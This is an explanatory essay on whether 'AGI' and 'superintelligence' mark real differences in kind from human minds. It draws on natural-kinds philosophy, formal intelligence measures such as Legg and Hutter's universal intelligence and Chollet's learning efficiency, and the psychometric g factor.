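# Whether "general" and "superintelligent" name real differences in kind between artificial and human minds

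## What it takes for a label to name a difference in kind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do or learn a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually measured against humans. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Researchers, companies and governments use both terms as though they marked divisions among minds, roughly as "mammal" does among animals. The terms might instead resemble "tall" or "middle-aged", which are useful words whose boundaries people set to suit their purposes.

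In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) calls AGI a marketing term. Two people could agree about every task Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Either "AGI" refers to something that a list of tasks doesn't settle, or they disagree only about how to use the word. To tell which, we need an account of what makes any label name a real division, and philosophers have several.

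### Where the two labels came from

Superintelligence is the older of the two ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition compares the machine's performance with that of humans but doesn't specify how the machine works.

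Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which preceded his book of the same name, kept the comparison and added a condition by defining a superintelligence as a *general* intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. He also listed what might put machines ahead. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Machines can have more memory, and people can copy them, so that each copy starts with everything its predecessors learned. Machines may also have better architectures and learning algorithms, which Bostrom called "qualitative" advantages, harder to predict and perhaps more important than speed or memory. He put "qualitative" in quotation marks, and much of the question about superintelligence is whether the word is literally true of these advantages.

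The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races written for a Foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud wanted a term for machines that could take over the work of soldiers, engineers and planners. The paper defines advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that people can use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Gubrud expected them to be only roughly human-like in form and to bypass human equivalence rather than stop at it.

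The term spread for different reasons. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as chess, which IBM's Deep Blue played, and wanted a name for the older, broader goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that sorted researchers, rather than machines, into those on the true path and those wasting their time.

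Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade systems on six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and to record separately whether each is narrow or general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says that general intelligence, artificial or natural, does not exist. A machine could easily satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. Musser says in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that machines reached AGI years ago by some older definitions but still lack essential faculties by others.

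Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, treats generality and level of ability as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were in his view general but barely articulate. Many writers confuse the two dimensions. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on future war from Marine Corps University, even defines "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as one thing. Treating them as one makes it impossible to ask whether one label marks a difference in kind and the other does not.

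### What makes a class a kind

A natural kind is a class whose members share properties because of something in the world, so learning about some members supports conclusions about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts the class of all pieces of zinc with a class containing Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Classes such as "culinary vegetables" fall between these extremes, since they are not arbitrary but reflect the interests of cooks.

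Kinds matter because people can draw inferences from them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* compares "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with "things that make a noise when stepped on". Someone who has dissected one dog knows roughly where to find the liver in the next, but stepping on a creaking floorboard teaches them nothing about dry leaves, because things in that class share only the noise they make. Philosophers call a label projectible when it supports inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones.

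Something man-made can still belong to a natural kind. Chemists can synthesise vitamin C, and it is the same compound found in an orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts rutherfordium, a synthetic element, as a good candidate for a natural kind. So the fact that AGI is artificial doesn't by itself settle whether it differs in kind from a human mind.

*Hidden essences.* Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave the best-known arguments that a kind has a nature beneath its surface. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches ours in every readily observable way, except that the clear, tasteless liquid in its rivers is made of a different molecule, XYZ. Most people judge that XYZ is not water. If they are right, something must consist of H2O to be water, and looking and behaving like water is not enough. Kripke argued that a metal with all the surface properties of gold but without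 atomic number 79 would not be gold. He also argued that surface properties are often unnecessary. If gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold is not yellow, rather than that there is no gold.

These arguments rely on intuition and on a further premise, which Nathan Salmon identified. To get from "this sample is H2O" to "all water must be H2O", we have to assume that being the same substance *consists in* having the same chemical structure. That is a claim about essences, and it does not follow from the theory of how words refer. The premise seems safe enough for chemistry, since structure explains so much of what a substance does. It is much less clear that minds have anything that plays the same role, and anyone who assumes they do has assumed most of the conclusion.

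*Property clusters.* Essences work badly in biology. No species, including the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, has a sequence of genes that belongs to all and only its members. Richard Boyd proposed looking instead for whatever holds the properties together. In what he called a homeostatic property cluster, some mechanism makes certain traits occur together and makes departures unlikely to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with human height. Very few people are taller than 2.5 metres. A mutation or a faulty pituitary gland can make someone that tall, but the condition brings serious disorders and often an early death, so extreme height stays rare. The mechanism may be inside the organism, such as gene exchange or development, or outside it, such as an ecological niche. A member can lack almost any one of the traits and still belong to the kind.

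*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies the account to minds. It proposes that general intelligence, in humans and potentially in machines, is a set of abilities together with the mechanisms that keep them together under stress. When stress weakens a person's working memory, for example, the person may direct attention more carefully or rely on long-term knowledge. On Reynolds's view, a model whose reasoning score collapses after a day's delay would have a profile of abilities but not general intelligence. This is only a proposal in a single-author preprint, but it gives a reason to measure how the remaining abilities hold up when one weakens, as well as how many abilities there are.

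Carl Craver doubts that the cluster account is as realist as it looks, because people have to decide when two mechanisms count as the same and where one ends and another begins, and those decisions depend partly on convention. Matthew Slater would rather drop the mechanism and ask only whether the cluster is stable enough to support inference and explanation. The difference matters for machines because engineers can often establish that a model's abilities go together long before they can explain why.

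Most biologists now classify organisms by ancestry. By that standard, an animal that evolved on another planet would not be a cat, even if it resembled one exactly. If kinds of mind were also defined by ancestry, no machine could share a kind with humans. Hardly anybody in the argument over AGI seems to want that result, which suggests that they classify minds by what those minds do, or how they do it, and not by where they came from.

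*Functional kinds.* Some classes group things by what they do, regardless of what they are made of or descended from. A human eye has a single lens and a fly's eye has hundreds, but both are eyes because they let the animal see. A clock can keep time with a pendulum, a quartz crystal or a trickle of water. Philosophers say that different materials *realise* the same function.

Philosophers disagree about whether such classes of artefacts are real kinds, and *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) surveys the dispute. The traditional view is that artefact kinds lack the standing of natural kinds. Its defenders ask, for example, whether a chair is still a chair while it is folded and cannot be used as a seat. Hilary Kornblith thinks that, for the most part, two artefacts belong to the same kind because they have the same function. Others accept some artefact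 kinds as real but require their members to share more than a function, such as a design or way of working.

A useful test of whether a label names a difference in kind is how much we can infer from it. If something is a clock, we can infer that it contains some regular process and that somebody can read the time from it, but not that a strong magnet will upset it, which is true of many mechanical watches but not of a water clock. Sometimes, though, there are few good ways to carry out a function, and we can infer more. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, presumably because optics allows only a few ways to form a sharp image, and somebody who understands one of these eyes can guess a good deal about the other. Gubrud's definition makes AGI a functional class, so how much we can infer from the label depends on how many different ways there are to do what a human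 mind does.

*Conventional classes.* A weed is a plant that grows where somebody does not want it. Dandelions are weeds in a lawn and a crop in a field of salad leaves, though the plant is the same in both. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition under which a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto does not meet the last condition, so astronomers stopped counting it as a planet, though Pluto itself had not changed. The astronomers chose which difference to name, but the difference was real, because the eight remaining planets dominate their orbits and Pluto shares its region with a belt of other bodies.

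John Dupré generalises from cases like this. In his "promiscuous realism" there are countless ways to sort the world, many of them real, and our interests determine which we use. Gardeners group calla lilies with other lilies and botanists do not, and Dupré thinks neither is wrong. Strong conventionalists go further and say that *no* classification reflects real divisions in nature, the botanist's no more than the cook's. Ian Hacking's reply seems right. People may invent a category, but whether it has any real cases is a separate question. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the category of child abuse in 1961, and investigators went on to find real cases. When investigators in Britain looked into reports of satanic ritual abuse in the 1990s, they found no evidence for the charges. Likewise, "AGI" could name something real even if somebody coined it to revive a research programme or uses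 it now to sell a product.

The label *jade* is old and useful, but it doesn't name a single kind. It covers two distinct minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are tough, take a polish and are often green, so a carver or jeweller loses little by treating them as one material. However, a chemist who analyses a piece of jadeite learns nothing about the composition of nephrite. The shared name therefore doesn't justify inferences from one mineral to the other beyond such surface properties.

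### Four tests

These accounts disagree about what a kind is, but they draw on much the same evidence. We can reduce that evidence to four questions to ask about a label, without first deciding which account is right.

- Inference: does the label support conclusions about new cases?
- Mechanism: does one mechanism explain the properties that the members share?
- Gap: is there a break between members and non-members, or a smooth gradient?
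- Interests: would the boundary survive a change in what we care about?

The inference test should count only properties that aren't already part of the label's definition. If "AGI" means a machine that passes a certain set of exams, predicting that the next AGI will pass them is empty. It would be more informative to predict that a machine that passes exams in law and mathematics can also learn to run a warehouse. A label must pass this test to name a kind, but passing isn't enough. We can reliably infer that positively charged things repel one another electrically, yet an up quark and a uranium nucleus hardly make up a single kind.

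The mechanism test is meant to detect cases like jade, where two different processes produce the same visible properties. In such cases, inferences hold for a while and then fail, typically under conditions nobody has tried. Craver's worry is that people can describe a mechanism in more or less detail, and with little enough detail nearly any two things work alike, so a fair use of the test has to state the level of detail.

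Philosophers disagree most about the gap test. John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, expected "chasms" between genuine species, saw only gradations between the groups that people actually name, and concluded that those groups were conventional. Brian Ellis, a modern essentialist, also insists that one kind cannot shade into another, because any border between them would then be set by people rather than by nature. The chemical elements meet this requirement, since chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and no nucleus has a number in between. Defenders of Boyd's clusters, which do not meet it, reject the requirement. An observed gap can also be misleading. Living humans and living chimpanzees are far apart partly because everything in between died out. Likewise, an apparent gap involving machines may only mean that nobody has built the intermediate systems yet.

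We can apply the interests test by imagining that people's interests change. Gold would still be distinct from platinum if everybody lost interest in it, but there would be no weeds if everybody gave up gardening and farming. OpenAI's charter definition does badly on this test because it refers to economically valuable work. A large enough shift in what people pay for could turn a machine into an AGI, or stop it from being one, without any change to its code. Dupré's view suggests a milder and probably fairer version of the test, in which we may choose a boundary according to our interests, as the astronomers did, provided that the boundary exists independently of those interests.

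| Label | Inference | Mechanism | Gap | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Strong: density, melting point, reactions | One: 79 protons in the nucleus | Sharp | Boundary stays |
| Tiger | Strong, with exceptions | One set: descent, interbreeding, development | Clear today, gradual in ancestry | Boundary stays |
| Clock | As far as the function reaches | Many | Unclear: is an egg timer a clock? | Depends partly on users |
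| Jade | Good for carvers, poor for chemists | Two | Runs through the middle of the class | Boundary goes |
| Weed | Very little | None in common | None | Boundary goes |

Gold is clearly a kind and weeds clearly are not, but most of the labels people argue about fall somewhere in between. For those, knowing which tests a label passes and which it fails is more informative than a single yes or no.

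### Vague borders and large differences

Two bad arguments turn up constantly in disputes about machine minds, one on each side.

Many real kinds have vague borders, so a sceptic can't show that "general intelligence" names nothing real just by pointing out that nobody can say exactly where it begins. Species produce hybrids, and some form rings around a mountain range or an ocean, in which each population can breed with its neighbours but the populations at the two ends cannot breed with each other. Darwin took the existence of intermediate forms as a reason to think that species differ from varieties only in degree, and he may have been right that no sharp line exists. Even so, a biologist can still infer things about an animal from the label "tiger". A mechanism that holds a cluster together can be real even if its effect weakens gradually at the edges.

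A vague border does rule out an exact date of arrival. Business Today reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, placed the start of the "AGI era" at "this model, the last one, or the next one". Critics could fairly complain that this doesn't define AGI, but it is roughly how a person would have to talk about crossing into a real kind with a blurred edge. A person would also talk this way about a word with no content, so the vagueness by itself isn't evidence for either side.

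A difference in kind is more than a difference in the amount of a shared quantity, and the way to establish one is to show what else changes. The size of machines' lead over us cannot alone show that they are a different kind of thing, although enthusiasts argue that it will. A gold bar weighs many millions of times more than a speck of gold dust, but both are gold. Neptunium and plutonium are different elements, although they differ by only one proton, 93 against 94. When a neptunium-239 nucleus decays, one of its neutrons turns into a proton, and the atom becomes plutonium. In one sense this is just a small increase in a shared quantity, the number of protons, but it is a difference in kind because so much else changes with it, including how the atom bonds with others.

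Some of the machine advantages Bostrom lists are differences in degree, and others may be differences in kind. A million-fold gain in speed is a difference in degree unless someone can show that thinking takes a new form at some speed. A different learning algorithm may be a difference in kind, because it might change what a mind can learn and which mistakes it makes.

### Opposite claims

Calling a machine generally intelligent puts it in a class with humans, while calling it superintelligent sets it apart from all of them, so the two labels are liable to fail in different ways. "General" could turn out to be like "jade", a single name for two different minerals, if humans and machines do similar things by such different means that what we know about one doesn't apply to the other where it matters. If the machines simply have more of what humans already have, "superintelligent" could mark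 only a difference of degree, as "very tall" does.

The same discovery can therefore strengthen the case for one label and weaken the case for the other. Evidence that machine minds work quite differently from ours would count against a common kind called "general" but leave more room for superintelligence as a kind of its own. Evidence that they work much as ours do would have roughly the reverse effect.

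One can also consistently accept both labels, since kinds can nest, as tigers do within mammals, and Bostrom's definition already makes every superintelligence a general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, one of the few researchers who embraced the term AGI early on, seems closer to accepting only "general". He told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". On that view, superintelligence differs from human intelligence only in degree, but generality could still be a real division among minds. Someone impressed by Bostrom's "qualitative" advantages, and doubtful that humans and chatbots have much in common, could reasonably accept only "superintelligent".

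## Whether intelligence is one quantity that minds have more or less of

People who use both labels usually picture a line, with narrow machines near the bottom, humans some way up, AGI level with humans, and superintelligence far above them. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this picture the linear model and point out that talk of an intelligence explosion depends on it. A curve of exponential growth in intelligence needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. If such a quantity exists, "general" and "superintelligent" mark points on a scale, as "warm" and "hot" do, though either could still name a difference in kind if enough else changed at that point. If it doesn't exist, the labels need some other basis. Several researchers have tried to define such a quantity with a formula, and each formula required a choice.

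### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and replaced each part of it with mathematics. The agent and the environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and so on. The agent's score is

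$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
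- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen "reference machine".
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one environment, the agent can go up or down. It earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the available reward halves each round. The best policy is to alternate. A program that remembers two rounds can learn this, but a basic program that keeps a table of which action earned a reward after which observation can't, because it ignores its own last action.

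The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is there because $E$ is infinite, so the environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, on the principle of Occam's razor, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. They defend this by pointing to ordinary intelligence tests, where someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments below that level.

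A program that acts at random scores near the bottom. Deep Blue also scores badly, because it earns reward only at chess, which carries little weight. Legg and Hutter place it below the basic table-keeping program, which can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans belong. People should do well in very simple environments, but so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses that a person might not score highly compared with some machine learning algorithms. The measure therefore provides a single scale, but nobody can say whether humans, the usual standard for "general", are near the top.

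### The reference machine

A reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter therefore thought the choice made little difference to $K$. A fixed number of bits hardly matters for the complexity of a long string, but $K$ is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a shift of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

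Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, however stupid, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short description and so a very large weight. An agent that follows the policy then scores as close to the maximum as we like, even if the policy is to do nothing. AIXI can also score close to zero. For this, they construct an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward after any other first action. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and agents that start with a different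 action score at least 0.999.

These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say what a natural one is. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily the machines can simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine raises the same problem in choosing the standard. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a little practical comfort. In it, Legg and Joel Veness turned the definition into a working test by sampling programs from one simple machine, and minor changes to that machine left the results qualitatively the same. They describe this as one data point, which seems fair.

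Once we have chosen a reference machine, an agent's score is a matter of fact, even though nobody can compute it exactly. For pure prediction, where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, changing the machine alters the number of mistakes by only a constant. For agents that act, changing the machine can change the ranking, so we can't use the measure to decide which of two minds is more intelligent until we have picked a machine. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite universal intelligence as a definition that looks value-neutral although intelligence, like health, involves judgements about which abilities are desirable. In Legg and Hutter's formula, such judgements can enter through the choice of reference machine, where they are hard to spot.

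### Efficiency at learning

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of one absolute scale for all minds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into new skills. Slightly simplified in notation, his formula is

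$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Here $T$ is a task within a chosen scope, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. $C$ runs over the courses of training that bring the system to that level, each with probability $P_C$. In the fraction, $P$ (priors) is the share of the solution the system had at the start, and $E$ (experience) is the relevant new information it received in training. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

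Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The rule "true if positive" fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. On Chollet's approach, a person who learns a new board game in fifty rounds is far more intelligent, with respect to that game, than a program that needs fifty million to reach the same standard. A program scores close to zero if its developers wrote the strategy into it.

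Chollet makes the choice of scope and values explicit. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and denies that general intelligence is a property that a system either has or lacks. In his view, humans are specialists. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route they do worse than a very simple algorithm. They solve two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. He recommends human tasks as the scope because they are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. "General" then means roughly "as broad and efficient as a human, at what humans do", which is a reasonable target for engineers, but its boundary is set by our interests.

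It is also doubtful that intelligence consists only of learning. Chollet treats the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the finished network as its non-intelligent product, which sounds odd because the network is what answers questions. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes acquisition efficiency, which is a flow, from intelligence, which is a stock. It defines this efficiency as the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy dissipated while it learns, so a deployed system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at that moment but not zero intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly suggests that efficient learning may be only one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are based on Chollet's definition,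 may measure aptitude for only one class of abstract puzzle.

### Breadth and level

Universal intelligence combines generality and level of ability in one number. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, pull the two apart. They plot $\psi(h)$, the agent's rate of success on tasks of difficulty $h$, and define capability as the area under the curve. Generality is the reciprocal of a quantity they call spread:

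$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2} \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A steady agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while a patchy agent solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5. Generality is the reciprocal of spread, so the steady agent, with a spread of 0, has infinite generality, and the patchy agent, with a spread of 5, has a generality of 0.2. By this definition, an assistant that could do a huge range of simple chores but nothing hard would count as highly general.

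In practice, high capability does not always come with high generality. Among 496 people who solved perceptual mazes, the correlation between capability and (normalised) generality was only 0.03. In a test of letter series, two programs based on arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the 48 human participants, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones that followed a different pattern. In another benchmark, however, simple reinforcement learning programs were more general than humans of similar capability.

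This approach also requires choosing a measure of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers. The most general program was a kind of decision tree when they measured difficulty by how many of a flower's nearest neighbours belonged to other species, and a support vector machine when they measured it by the number of conditions needed to classify the flower.

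The three definitions sort minds differently:

| Definition | Would class together | Would split |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | A table-keeping program and AIXI, as low and high points on one scale | Deep Blue from broad learners, however well it plays |
| Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills | A child and any machine that learns human tasks from little data | A person who learned chess from a program with equal skill built in |
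| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues: reliable success up to a level of difficulty | A simple household assistant and a polymath, if each fails only above their own level | Two agents with equal capability, one steady and one patchy |

Different measures of intelligence would probably rate a large language model differently. Chollet's formula gives it a much lower score if its vast training data counts as experience. Its generality depends on how often it fails easy tasks, and nobody has computed its universal intelligence.

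### The weighting argument

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that these difficulties are unavoidable. Their argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. To get a single number out of this, we have to sort the goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts.
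4. No way of sorting and weighing them is privileged.
5. So any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary.

Some writers argue that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

A ranking is very easy to change. Suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three families of tasks, and agent B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7.

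| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of three families | **0.67** | 0.63 |
| Third family counted as two | 0.55 | **0.65** |

If the third family is physical work, somebody could sensibly count it as two families, such as handling objects and finding one's way around, without changing their mind about how important anything is. If the other two families split the remaining weight equally, B takes the lead once the third has more than 37.5 per cent of the total, not far above the 33.3 per cent it has in a plain average. The example also assumes that 0.9 on one family is equivalent to 0.9 on another, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out is almost never the case.

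The argument is strong against anyone who claims to have *the* number, but step 4 is easy to overstate. Some weightings are plainly wrong, even if none is uniquely right. A scale that gave chess 99 per cent of the weight would put Deep Blue above nearly every human, and nobody would accept it as a measure of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. We can therefore ask whether all the reasonable weightings rank two agents in the same order. If they all give the third family between 20 and 35 per cent, A is ahead of B whatever the exact figure. If they range from 20 to 50, there is no fact about which agent is more intelligent overall, though there are still facts about what each can do.

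One could also reject step 1 by arguing that intelligence is something inside a system that causes its successes, and that test scores are only evidence of it. A doctor with three thermometers can weight their readings by accuracy, without deciding how much she values each one. Similarly, if a single inner property drove performance across tasks, the right weights for the test scores would be the ones that estimated it best. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that such a property would partly answer their objection, but they aren't convinced that it exists.

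### Better at everything

Some comparisons need no weights. If agent C scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8, it *dominates* A and B, meaning that it beats both on every family and so comes out ahead whatever the weights. Ranking agents only by dominance gives a partial order, which places C above the other two and leaves A and B unranked against each other. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, uses an order of this type. He considers both Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's "highly subjective", because they assess software apart from the hardware and surroundings on which its success depends. In his alternative, one system is more adaptable than another if it completes all the tasks the other completes and more.

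Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it to outdo every human at every intellectual activity, so it needs no scale of overall intelligence. Bostrom's definition is slightly weaker because "virtually all domains" permits exceptions. Applying it means counting domains, which involves some weighting, though the choice of weights may matter little. If a machine led humans by 0.3 in 99 domains out of 100 and trailed by 0.3 in the last, the humans would come out ahead only if that one domain had more than half the total weight.

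The qualification "of interest" matters more. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across *all* computable environments, because wherever two agents choose differently, some environment rewards one of them forever for its choice and gives the other nothing. A superintelligence can therefore dominate us only over a limited list of domains, which people have to draw up. Choosing domains is still less troublesome than choosing weights, because adding domains may leave two agents unranked but can't reverse which one dominates.

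Dominance is much less useful for defining "general". A partial order may not contain a human level that a machine could reach. A machine that is far better than people at mathematics but worse at folding laundry is not below, equal to or above them overall. If it later overtook them at laundry and everything else, it would become superior without ever having been equal overall. The usual progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence therefore needs a single scale of intelligence to define AGI, but not to define superintelligence.

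Even so, dominance alone wouldn't make a superintelligence different in kind from us, just as it doesn't make an adult different in kind from a small child. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any machine will dominate us, because they expect humans to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. This forecast doesn't follow from the weighting argument.

### If abilities go together

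The weights matter less when abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information *to the extent* that the correlations are weak. Suppose two examiners grade the same group on three families of tasks, with scores equally spread out in each. One examiner puts 80 per cent of the weight on the first family and 10 per cent on each of the others, while the second puts 80 per cent on the third family and 10 per cent on each of the others. If the three sets of scores are unrelated, the examiners' overall marks have a correlation of only 0.26. If every pair of families has a correlation of 0.8, the overall marks have a correlation of 0.89, and the examiners will mostly agree about who did best.

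Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a limiting case in which two agents are both fully general, in their sense of the term, and the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Such minds could be ranked from less to more intelligent, but only if the same scale of difficulty fits both. Multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard for a person, while the same multiplication is trivial for a calculator. A machine that performs unevenly on a scale of what humans find hard might therefore perform consistently on another scale.

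People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor, so how we weight the tests may not matter much when we compare one person with another. But that correlation was measured among humans, so it doesn't tell us how to rank a machine against a person when each does better on different tests.

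## Whether a common factor in test scores is a real property of minds

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He suggested that all mental tests draw on a single quantity, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. Psychologists call the pattern of correlations the positive manifold, and it has held up extremely well. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50 and cites similar patterns in orangutans, dogs and deer.

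The correlations among test scores are the best empirical case that "general intelligence" names something real, because they don't depend on how anybody weights the tests. How good the case is depends on what produces the correlations.

### Extracting a factor

Suppose many people take three tests and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

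We first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes 3 units of variance in total. We then look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{3}$, and the variance of the sum is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(3 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.6) = 2.2$$

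The first component therefore accounts for 2.2 of the 3 units, or 73 per cent, and the other two account for 0.4 each. If $n$ tests all correlate at $r$, the first component's share is $(1 + (n-1)r)/n$.

These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests. Three unrelated tests still give a first component with 33 per cent of the variance. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.6 give 63 per cent, compared with 73 for three, so a short battery looks more unified than a long one at the same correlation. The percentages also depend on the method. Factor analysis, which is closer to what Spearman did, is designed to separate the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each. Applied to the same three tests, it finds one factor that explains 60 per cent of the variance, and each test has a correlation of 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with that factor.

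If all the correlations are positive, the first component must mathematically give every test a positive weight. Such a component only summarizes the correlations, though researchers sometimes present it as a further discovery.

### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the correlations could arise without any general ability. A mind might consist of 1,000 small processes whose strengths vary across people independently of one another. If each test draws on 600 of these at random, any two tests will share about 360, because each process used by the first has a 60 per cent chance of being used by the second. If a test score is the sum of the strengths of its processes, the correlation between two tests will be 360/600, or 0.6, on average. A psychologist who analysed three such tests would find that the first component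 accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance, as before.

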